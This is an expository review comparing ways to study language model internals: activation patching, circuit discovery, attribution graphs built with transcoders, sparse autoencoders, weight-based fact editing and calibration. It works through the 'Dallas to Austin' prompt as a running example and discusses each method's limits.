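# Methods for interpreting language model internals: mechanistic, geometric, editing and calibration approaches compared

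## Four ways to study what happens inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Software then picks a piece, appends it and runs the model again. Engineers design the training procedure, but the procedure sets the billions of numbers inside the network, and those numbers have no labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "interpretability" to mean trying to find out what a model has learned and why it acts as it does, beyond recording its outputs.

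Researchers study what happens inside a language model in four main ways. They trace the steps by which it arrives at an answer, measure the shape of its internal representations, rewrite single facts in its weights, or test whether its confidence matches its accuracy, a property known as calibration. These methods yield different kinds of evidence, and it is easy to use one kind to support a claim that needs another. Barez and colleagues note, as a common example, that showing an intervention changes a behavior is a much weaker claim than having identified the mechanism behind it.

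### From tokens to a probability

Take the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". A tokenizer first splits it into tokens, which may be words, word fragments or special characters. For each token the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers, in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. In GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, the vector has 1,600 entries. It is the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the work of each layer as two additions:

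h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream entering the layer, and h″ is the stream leaving it. The equations omit the normalization that rescales the vector before each step.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head compares the current vector with itself and all earlier vectors, and turns the comparisons into proportions that sum to one. It then applies a learned linear transformation to these vectors, mixes them in those proportions, and adds the result to the residual stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the pair of matrices that determines where a head attends from the pair that determines what it carries over. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, or feed-forward layers) process each position separately, so whatever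 the model computes at "Dallas" can reach the final token "is", where the model must produce the answer, only through attention.

An MLP layer multiplies the vector by one matrix to get a longer vector, with 6,400 entries in GPT-2 XL. It passes each entry through a nonlinear function, then multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. Each entry of the longer vector is a neuron. Researchers often treat the two matrices as a memory, in which the first detects a pattern, such as a mention of Dallas, and the second outputs information associated with it. This is an interpretation, but a productive one, since the best-known methods for editing facts change the second matrix. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so much of the research studies features instead. Features are properties of the input that the model represents, usually as directions in the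 space of activations.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Because the layers only add to the residual stream, the logit for "Austin" is, to a good approximation, a sum with one term for the original embedding and one for each attention head and MLP layer. This makes it feasible to examine each component's contribution separately. However, the terms cover only direct contributions. If a later MLP layer depends on something an early head supplies, that effect of the head is counted in the MLP layer's term.

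The matrices in this account are weights, or parameters, which are fixed by training and stay the same for every prompt. The residual stream, the neuron values and the logits are activations, which the model computes afresh for each input. Overwriting an activation therefore affects only one run, while changing a weight affects every later run that uses it, including runs on prompts unrelated to the purpose of the change.

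### One prompt, four questions

The Dallas prompt comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), where it begins with the word "Fact:". The paper examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes it with "Austin". The answer depends on Dallas being in Texas, which the prompt doesn't state. A model could go from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Alternatively, as Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes, it could have seen the same question in training and memorized the answer. Both routes produce the same word, so the output alone doesn't show which one the model used.

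The prompt has since become a stock example. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, use a set of such capital-city questions to test an automated form of the analysis, following earlier work on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses the prompt with Google's Gemma-2-2B, as do Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. Both models are small and, by late 2026, old. Researchers outside the company that trains a model can generally study its internals only if its weights are public.

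To find the steps by which the model computed "Austin", researchers usually begin with an attribution graph, which maps how features influenced each other and the output on one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues treat such a graph as a source of hypotheses, which must be tested by intervening on activations. Researchers suppress the features that seem to stand for Texas, or replace them with those of another state, and see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts. If the model had simply memorized the sentence, changing the Texas features should make little difference.

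Researchers can also study how Dallas, Texas and Austin are arranged in activation space. A vector with 1,600 entries is a point in a 1,600-dimensional space, and different prompts produce different points. Researchers can ask whether Texan cities lie close together, whether a consistent direction leads from cities to their states, or how many dimensions the points actually spread across. Answering these questions requires statistics over many activations, because a single point can't reveal an arrangement. The statistics show what information is present and how it is arranged, but not whether the model uses that arrangement when it computes "Austin". Barez and colleagues make the same distinction for probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from activations. They say a probe identifies what someone can decode, and supports a causal claim only after an intervention has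 tested the direction it found.

Suppose someone changes the model's weights to place Dallas in Ohio. The evidence is the model's behavior before and after the edit. An easy check is whether it completes "Dallas is in the state of" with "Ohio". The original prompt is a harder check, because the answer should now be "Columbus", which the edit did not specify. The edit should also leave unrelated behavior alone, a property called locality, so the model should still place Houston in Texas. A user could get "Columbus" more easily by stating in the prompt that Dallas has moved to Ohio, but that changes only activations, and the old fact returns in the next conversation. A successful edit also doesn't show where the model stored the fact, because the place where information can be read, the place where it has causal effect and the place where an edit works may all differ.

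The last approach, calibration, measures how often the model is right at a given level of confidence. If the model gives "Austin" a probability of 0.9, that single prediction cannot show whether the model is well calibrated. A researcher has to collect many questions with known answers, select those the model answered with a confidence of about 0.9, and count the correct answers. If the model is calibrated, about nine in ten will be correct. Ferrando and colleagues note that tokens with equivalent meanings often compete for probability, so a low next-token probability for one wording need not mean low confidence in the fact.

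Measuring calibration doesn't require access to the model's internals. It takes only a list of the model's answers, its confidence scores and the correct answers, and the model can state the scores in words. Calibration is included here because the other three methods do not, by themselves, test the model's confidence against the truth. A trace can explain a wrong answer as thoroughly as a right one, and an orderly internal map of American cities can still have Dallas in the wrong place. The Ohio edit counts as a success when the model asserts a falsehood with full confidence.

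The same is true of measures of confidence that researchers compute from the model's own probabilities. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) measure entropy, which is how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and record the lowest average that each model reaches on generic text. They state explicitly that this measures confidence, not calibration, because they don't compare it with accuracy.

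### Separate origins

The four lines of work developed largely separately. Geometry is the oldest. Barez and colleagues point to Elman, who in 1991 applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the hidden states of a small recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word. Between 2016 and 2019, natural language processing researchers trained many probes to see which linguistic properties a layer's activations carried. Circuit tracing took much of its vocabulary from research on image models, where Olah and colleagues set out a "Circuits" program in 2020 that others then extended to language. Calibration has its own literature, which Chakraborty and colleagues follow from work by Guo and colleagues in 2017 on calibration error to later studies of whether language models can tell what they know. Fact editing was more closely tied to tracing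 from early on. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to identify the internal states that seemed decisive for a fact, and then tried their editing method, ROME, at various layers and tokens. In 2026, Chakraborty and colleagues still described calibration, representational geometry and mechanistic interpretability as three separate lines.

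### Criteria for comparing them

Each line of research has its own measures of success, and a high score on one line's measures is weak evidence of success on another's. Four broader criteria allow a comparison, though not all of them apply to every approach. For example, a calibration test does not edit the model, so the downsides of an edit matter only if someone acts on the test's result.

Semantic detail is how specifically a method describes the meaning of what a model represents or computes. Lindsey and colleagues' account of the Dallas prompt has separate groups of features for "Texas", for the concept "capital" and for "say a capital", which promotes the output of a capital city's name. The labels are human judgments, and Lindsey and colleagues call them very rough. They are still far more specific than the participation ratio used by Chakraborty and colleagues, which is a single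 number for how evenly the variance of activations from 100 prompts spreads across dimensions. That number can help to tell two models apart, but it doesn't identify the concepts they represent.

Scalability concerns how much more labor and compute a method needs for longer prompts, larger models and more behaviors. Patel and colleagues estimate that annotating one attribution graph by hand takes one to two researcher-hours. In their automated pipeline, the language model GPT-5 mini describes the features and groups them. This costs about five cents for a graph pruned to 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one with about 585. The pipeline saves only on annotation. It requires already trained transcoders, the sparse networks that supply the features by approximating the model's MLP layers, and each graph still covers a single prompt.

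Editing methods can be compared by the compute and data they need and by their side effects. MEMIT, a 2022 method that can write many facts into a model at once, was originally designed to process about 44 million tokens for each layer it edits, to record the internal vectors whose outputs the edit should preserve. In *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025) report that this step takes 36 hours on one GPU for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and about 40 hours for Llama-2-7B. They got comparable editing performance in a few minutes with less than 0.4 percent of the tokens, so the compute for this step is no longer much of an obstacle for models of this size. They left the effect of the shorter step on the model's performance on other tasks to later work.

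Robustness to bypass is the degree to which an edit or a detector keeps working when the model can produce the same behavior by another route. For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Haiku has a "shortcut" alongside the two-step computation through Texas. An edit that moves Dallas to Ohio by altering only the link between Dallas and Texas could leave a direct association between "Dallas" and "Austin" intact, so the model could still give the old answer. Testing only which state the model places Dallas in would not reveal this. A detector that responded only to active "Texas" features would also miss the shortcut.

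## Tracing a computation from prompt to answer

To find out whether an internal state matters to an answer, researchers change the state and run the model again. The basic technique is activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with its value from another. The usual experiment takes three runs:

1. Clean run. The model processes the Dallas prompt as written. The researchers save its activations and note the probability of "Austin".
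2. Corrupted run. They spoil the part of the input that the answer depends on, for instance by adding random noise to the vector for "Dallas", or by writing "Oakland" instead.
3. Restored run. They give the model the corrupted input again, but at one token and layer they overwrite the activation with its clean value. The model computes everything downstream of that point as usual.

Suppose the probability of "Austin" is 0.80 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.55 in the restored run. The corruption cost 0.70, and restoring one state won back 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45, or 64 percent of the gap. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, treat such a difference as an indirect effect, a measure from the statistics of cause and effect:

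IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here m is a measure of the output, x is the input, z₁ is the natural value of the internal state z, and z₂ is the value researchers force on it. With the corrupted prompt as x, the formula gives 0.10 − 0.55 = −0.45. Researchers who restore states usually flip the sign so that a helpful state gets a positive score. The percentages for different states don't add up to 100. The residual stream at "Dallas" carries much the same information after one layer as after the next, so restoring it at either layer might recover 64 percent.

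The choice of corruption affects which activations the experiment identifies. If the corrupted prompt has "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", the experiment picks out activations that distinguish Texas from California. It will miss those that encode the request for a state capital, because both prompts share them. Swapping in a real alternative also ensures that every patched value is one the model produces on some text, which isn't true of noise.

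### Sufficiency and necessity

A restored run tests whether a state is sufficient to bring the answer back, given whatever the corruption left intact. Putting a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the state is necessary. A state can be sufficient without being necessary. If a model can reach "Austin" both through Texas and by a direct association with Dallas, restoring either route may bring the answer back, while disabling either one alone may change nothing. The philosopher David Lewis's definition of causal dependence, which Mueller and colleagues take as their starting point, requires that the effect occur with the cause and not occur without it, but many interpretability results establish only one of these conditions.

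Causal tracing is the restored-run experiment applied to factual recall. In their work on ROME, Meng and colleagues ran it on GPT-2 XL with about a thousand factual statements. They added noise to the subject's tokens, then restored the residual stream at one token and one layer at a time, which takes 480 restored runs for a ten-token prompt in a 48-layer model. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points.

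The late layers at the final token also mattered, which is unsurprising, since the model is about to produce the answer there. At the more surprising site, in the middle layers, restoring MLP outputs alone had a larger effect than restoring attention outputs alone. The researchers inferred that MLP layers retrieve a fact when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later carries it to the end of the prompt. The measurement is evidence of where activations have a causal effect, but it doesn't show where an edit would work.

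### From single states to circuits

Patching single states shows which locations in a model matter, but not how they work together. A circuit is a set of model parts and connections that researchers think carries out one behavior. Wang and colleagues (2023) described the best-known circuit in a language model, a circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, which has 144 attention heads. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) give a typical prompt in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The correct next word is "Mary".

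Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output and identified 26 heads in seven roles. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Induction heads detect the same repetition using information from previous token heads. S-inhibition heads bring the result to the final position, where it reduces attention to "John". Name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it into the output, while negative name movers lower that name's score. Backup name movers contribute little in normal operation, but when the researchers disabled the name movers, the backups took over the copying and the model's preference for "Mary" fell only slightly. Testing the name movers only by removing them would therefore have made them seem unimportant.

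To check a circuit as a whole, researchers ablate everything outside it, meaning that they overwrite those activations with uninformative values, and see how much of the behavior survives. MIB defines faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the difference in logits between the two candidate answers, N is the full model, C is the circuit alone and ∅ is the model with every part ablated. If the three differences are 4.0 for the full model, 3.5 for the circuit and 0 for the empty one, f is 0.875. Wang and colleagues used a somewhat different measure, and found that their 26 heads kept about 87 percent of the full model's logit difference. A high score is weak evidence without the circuit's size, because a "circuit" that includes the whole model always scores 1.

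### Searching for circuits automatically

The study of names took much manual work on one sentence pattern in a small model. In 2023 Conmy and colleagues automated part of this work. Their algorithm works backward from the output, testing each connection and dropping those whose removal barely changes the result. On one task in GPT-2 Small it kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. But exact patching needs a separate forward pass for every connection it tests, and larger models have many more connections.

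Attribution patching avoids this with a first-order approximation. It estimates the effect of changing an activation from a to a′ as

effect ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

If an activation falls from 2.0 to 1.0 and the gradient is 0.3, the estimated change in the output is −0.3. One backward pass supplies the gradients for all activations, so the number of passes no longer grows with the number of connections. The estimate assumes that the output changes at a constant rate between the two values, so it is inaccurate where the response curves or flattens. Integrated gradients, a common fix, averages the gradient over several points between the two values; MIB used five points.

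The benchmark compares such methods on four tasks and four open models of up to 8 billion parameters. For each method, the researchers build circuits of different sizes, from 0.1 percent of the model's connections up to all of them, and measure how far faithfulness departs from 1 across that range. Zero is the best possible score. These are some results on the task with the two names:

| Method | GPT-2 Small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Llama-3.1 8B |
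|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | too slow to run |
| First-order approximation | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| The same, with integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| First-order approximation, selecting whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

The approximations are good enough that there is little reason to use exact patching. Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have given it too few examples because it is so slow. They also note that it tests each connection alone, which may not predict what happens when many are patched at once, a problem the approximations share. On a harder task, grade-school science questions from the Challenge portion of a standard test, the best method scored only 0.18 on Llama, so the good scores on the names task shouldn't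 be taken as typical.

### Attribution graphs

The circuits in MIB consist of attention heads, MLP layers or parts of these, and each component usually has several functions. Attribution graphs use features instead, which are easier to label.

Researchers begin by replacing the MLP layers. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders to imitate each MLP layer with a wider layer in which few units are active at a time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the methods paper behind the Dallas study, use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of the MLP at that layer and every later one:

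aˡ = JumpReLU(W_enc xˡ)

ŷˡ = the sum over all layers k ≤ l of W_dec(k→l) aᵏ

The vector xˡ is the residual stream at layer l, aˡ holds the feature activations, and ŷˡ is the estimate of the MLP's output. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training penalizes both the error in ŷ and the amount of feature activity. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a given token.

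The imitation is imperfect, so researchers compute the difference between the real MLP output and the estimate at every layer and token for the prompt under study, then add it back as a fixed error term. They also hold the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values from the original run. The resulting "local replacement model" gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the features are right.

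With these quantities fixed, the influence of one feature on another becomes a multiplication:

edge = activation of the source × effective weight

The effective weight adds up all the linear routes from the source feature's output to the target feature's input, including those through attention heads. Suppose a "Texas" feature has activation 2, and its effective weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5. The edge is 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. If a "say a capital" feature contributes 0.6, another feature −0.2 and an error term 0.3, the target's pre-activation, the value that goes into JumpReLU, is 1.0 + 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.7. With a threshold of 1.0, the feature is active at 1.7. Without the Texas feature, the pre-activation would be 0.7, below the threshold, and the activation would drop to zero. The edges add up exactly to the pre-activation, but removing the Texas feature lowers the target's activation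 by 1.7, more than its edge of 1.0.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers prune. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges entering each node so that they sum to one. In the resulting matrix A, the product of the entries along a path gives the path's strength. Adding up paths of all lengths gives

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

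which scores each node by its total influence on the output, direct and indirect. They keep the most influential nodes and edges. On one sample prompt, the default setting left 55 nodes, with a completeness score of 0.70. Completeness is roughly the share of important inputs to the graph's nodes that come from features or tokens and not from error terms, with pruned nodes counted as error. A milder setting raised it to 0.87 but left 236 nodes to interpret. Finally, a person labels the surviving features and groups related ones into "supernodes".

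### The Dallas graph and its tests

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. Both routes then feed "say Austin" features. Some edges skip steps, such as the one through which "Texas" directly promotes the output "Austin". The shortcut appears as a direct edge from "Dallas".

This account describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself by setting each group of features to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but had little effect on "Texas". Suppressing "say a capital" made Haiku produce something other than a capital.

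They then built a graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", took its "California" features, and activated them in the Dallas prompt while suppressing "Texas". The model answered "Sacramento". This is the strongest evidence that the model uses "Texas" as an intermediate step in answering the original prompt. For places that aren't US states, they sometimes had to activate the substituted features more strongly to change the answer.

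Some of the other agreement between graph and experiment is less impressive. The patching procedure clamps activations up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer match the graph's direct edges by construction. Ameisen and colleagues also usually try several layers and report the one with the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge the first problem and rely mostly on changes in the model's output. They also fixed their labels and groups before measuring any effects.

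In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues found similar results when they steered automatically labeled clusters of MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Steering a cluster labeled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, with a probability of 93.4 percent. This resembles what happened in Claude when "say a capital" was disabled. Steering the "Dallas Texas" cluster reduced the probability of "Austin" to 52.7 percent, with "Oklahoma" next at 22.1 percent. "Austin" remained the top answer, so the model may have another route to it, or the cluster may just have missed some of the relevant neurons. Steering many other clusters, including one labeled "western state capitals", made almost no difference.

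Attribution graphs began as one company's result. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have since collaborated on replications and extensions, which they published on Neuronpedia, a public platform for exploring features.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the explanations cover a small fraction of what the model does.

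Part of the shortfall is reconstruction error, which was 21.7 percent for the Claude 3.5 Haiku transcoder and 11.5 percent for a smaller 18-layer model's. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the smaller model with the transcoder in place of the MLPs and no error terms, its top prediction matched the original's half the time. They measured this only on tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so easy cases didn't inflate the figure. Error terms stand for whatever the features failed to capture, and nobody can label them or trace them further back. In one disguised request for malware, written in scrambled capitals, nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the graph could not show what had activated the model's refusal features.

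Frozen attention is a worse problem for some prompts than for others. A graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the final token, but not why the heads attended to "Dallas". Often this doesn't matter much, but it did for another prompt, in which Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that responds to tokens following "(B)". It didn't show how the model selected 1945, because that part of the computation determined where the heads attended.

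Researchers who already have a hypothesis about this sort of step can test it in other ways. A second part of MIB tests the hypothesis that models answer multiple-choice questions by computing the position of the right option and then fetching its letter. Mueller and colleagues searched for directions in activation space that encode this position and swapped their values between questions. With the best supervised method, at the best layer, the output changed as predicted in 88 percent of cases for Gemma-2-2B and 84 percent for Llama-3.1 8B. They had less success with addition. If a model carries the one, then giving "17 + 25" the carry value from "30 + 47", where there is nothing to carry, should turn 42 into 32. At best, the output matched this kind of prediction in 65 percent of cases for Llama and 44 percent for Gemma. Either the methods failed to find the carry variable or the models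 don't add that way. The second explanation is quite plausible, since Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 through parallel paths, one for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum.

It's also hard to generalize from graphs of single prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a "say during" feature active on all of them, but each feature they found covered only some contexts. Larger transcoders tended to have narrower features. The weights between features don't depend on the prompt and could in principle give a general wiring diagram, but many large weights have no effect because they connect features that are never active together.

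A transcoder is also specific to one version of the model. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) used MEMIT to change single facts in Gemma-2-2B, then built graphs with the original transcoder. They measured the replacement score, which is related to completeness but stricter, since it counts only unbroken explanations from input to output. The score fell by a median of about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact but barely changed on related, unedited facts. Training the transcoder further on the edited model did not restore the score.

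### Can the transcoder learn the wrong mechanism?

Even a transcoder that reproduced every activation might not reproduce the mechanism. A paper on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread demonstrated this with the absolute value function, which two neurons compute exactly as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Transcoders trained on this computation can learn a different one.

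The 2026 paper *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a more specific failure in a toy model that computes logical functions, where the researchers knew the true circuit. The cross-layer transcoder produced the right output but replaced chains of several steps with sums of single steps, omitting the intermediate computation. The penalty on feature activity can encourage this, since a transcoder that writes directly to later layers needs fewer active features. The evidence from real language models is weaker. Transcoders confined to single layers sometimes imply a sharply different circuit for the same behavior, but the researchers call this evidence preliminary in a LessWrong post of the same title, which reports a one-week research sprint.

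Ameisen and colleagues had noticed the risk that cross-layer transcoders can hide intermediate steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features at the first layer. Such merging is much of the cross-layer version's appeal, because it shortens the average path from 3.7 steps to 2.3 and makes the graph readable. It is misleading only if the chain does more than repeat one feature.

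For the Dallas prompt, this objection applies more to the shortcut, the direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin", than to the route through Texas. The known failure hides intermediate steps, so it gives no particular reason to doubt one that does appear, and the California swap tested the Texas step in the real model. But a transcoder with this flaw might produce the direct edges, and showing how much Claude 3.5 Haiku relies on them would require separate interventions.

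Predictions from the graphs are fairly accurate close to the point of intervention and poor further away. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect on the second feature of ablating the first in the real model. When they made the same change in the real and the replacement model, the resulting changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies compounded over later layers.

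### Cheaper graphs and automated labels

Researchers have made more progress on reducing compute than on these problems. Training a cross-layer transcoder takes a lot of compute, and Anthropic hasn't released its training code. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents an open library that was used to train one for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. The transcoder has about a million features, with 65,536 at each of 16 layers. Compression reduced the stored activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4. Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of around 0.8 and completeness of around 0.95 across GPT-2 and this model. Those are good scores, though for models far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method still freezes attention, and Draye and colleagues still list training compute among its main limitations.

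In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used single-layer transcoders to study Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, and they describe this as the largest feature-circuit study on open models. Each graph covers only one prompt, so they made a graph for every example in a dataset and selected the relevant features with a fixed rule. On prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", they found features for "accountant" that led the model to choose "an" over "a". Switching these features off reduced the probability of "an", and multiplying them by five raised it in cases the model had got wrong. Multiplying random features did not help. A mechanism found in one model may also be missing from another. Claude 3.5 Haiku had chosen rhyme words in advance and built lines of verse toward them, but the Qwen models seldom did.

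A person still needs an hour or two to annotate each graph, although Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained reader can often spot key mechanisms within ten minutes. Validation can add to that time. Several teams have tried to automate the labeling. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) have a language model write four or five variants of the original prompt with different content, and group features by how they respond across the variants. On 100 two-step questions about capitals, Patel and colleagues' pipeline found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97. It missed the relevant features in two graphs, and the remaining graph had none. Doubling the activations of these groups raised the probability of the correct answer, and switching them off lowered it.

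That success rate is far above one in four, but researchers already knew the method worked on the capitals task. Patel and colleagues also ran the pipeline on 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had another language model pick the ten most promising graphs, and judged two of them interesting. In one, river-related features were active before the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the text hadn't mentioned water. On arithmetic, the pipeline's labels were too coarse to recover structure that earlier studies had found.

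## Choosing the units of explanation: neurons, learned features or written descriptions

An attribution graph can be no more specific than its nodes, so the choice of unit limits the semantic detail of an explanation before any tracing starts. If Lindsey and colleagues had drawn the Dallas graph with whole MLP layers as nodes, they might have found that some middle layer mattered at "Dallas", but not that it contributed "Texas". With very specific units, however, a label may describe an artifact of the researchers' tools rather than something the model uses.

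Neurons are the obvious unit because every model has them and finding them takes no extra training. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A well-known neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If we know only that such a neuron is active, we still know little about what it contributes on a particular input.

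The leading explanation has been superposition, which the Transformer Circuits Thread explored in 2022 with toy models small enough for researchers to see how polysemanticity arises. On this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular. An activation x with n entries is then a sum over m feature directions, with m much larger than n:

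x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

Most feature strengths are zero on any given input. As a crude illustration, take three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first is active, at strength 1, reading along either of the other directions gives −0.5, which a ReLU turns into the correct value of zero. If the first two are both active at strength 1, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. The packing works as long as features are seldom active together, but neither of the two axes corresponds to a single feature.

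### Sparse autoencoders

If activations really are sparse sums of this kind, a second network might recover the directions. This is the purpose of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list z, using a function f, such as ReLU, that sets many entries to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from z, and each column of its matrix is the direction of one learned feature. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty, which is λ times the sum of the feature activations. A larger λ leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction worse. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the strongest features. Korznikov and colleagues trained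 SAEs with 73,728 features for Gemma-2-2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 entries.

Unlike a transcoder, an SAE reconstructs the same activation it takes as input. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, which showed that the method could work beyond small models, something that had been in doubt early on.

In feature splitting, a larger sparse autoencoder divides one feature into several narrower ones, so "Texas" might become "cities in Texas" and "Texas law". Because researchers choose the autoencoder's size, they also partly choose how detailed the model's concepts seem to be.

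Absorption follows more directly from the sparsity penalty. Suppose the activation at "Dallas" is the sum of a "Texas" direction and a "Dallas" direction, which are perpendicular and each of length one. An SAE with a separate feature for each needs two activations of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If its "Dallas" feature instead points along the diagonal between the two directions, a single activation of 1.41 reconstructs the same vector for a penalty of 1.41λ, so training favors this solution. The "Texas" feature then doesn't activate on "Dallas" but still activates on other mentions of the state, and a researcher who checked only that feature would wrongly conclude that the model hadn't represented Texas.

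SAEs are also unstable. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting values learned different features. If the features already existed in the model, two training runs should find mostly the same ones.

### Tests against random baselines

Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial 100-dimensional activations, which they generated from 3,200 known directions with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version, where some directions were much more common than others, the SAEs explained 71 percent of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent, while another design recovered only 3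 of the 3,200, even though most researchers would have called its reconstruction reasonably good.

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so the team compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines whose training was restricted. In the first, they froze the decoder's directions at random values. In the second, they froze the encoder, which determines the patterns that activate each feature. In the third, they let the decoder's directions move but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.

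The handicapped SAEs did well on the usual benchmarks. In the test of feature labels, one language model describes a feature from passages that activate it, and a second uses the description to guess which of 100 passages activate the feature. The second model was right 90 percent of the time for ordinary SAEs and 88 percent for the third baseline. A causal benchmark transfers feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still has Parisians speaking French. Ordinary SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74 in most settings, and the third baseline scored as high as 0.78.

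The third baseline is only partly random. When a direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point, 36 percent of its squared length can still come from training, which leaves a lot of freedom in 2,304 dimensions. The fully frozen versions did worse. They scored about 0.57 to 0.63 on the causal benchmark and explained around 60 percent of the variance, compared with 85 percent for an ordinary SAE. So training does improve the features, but a good score doesn't prove that they are the model's own. Korznikov and colleagues present the result as a criticism of the benchmarks, not a verdict on SAEs, and they did not test transcoders.

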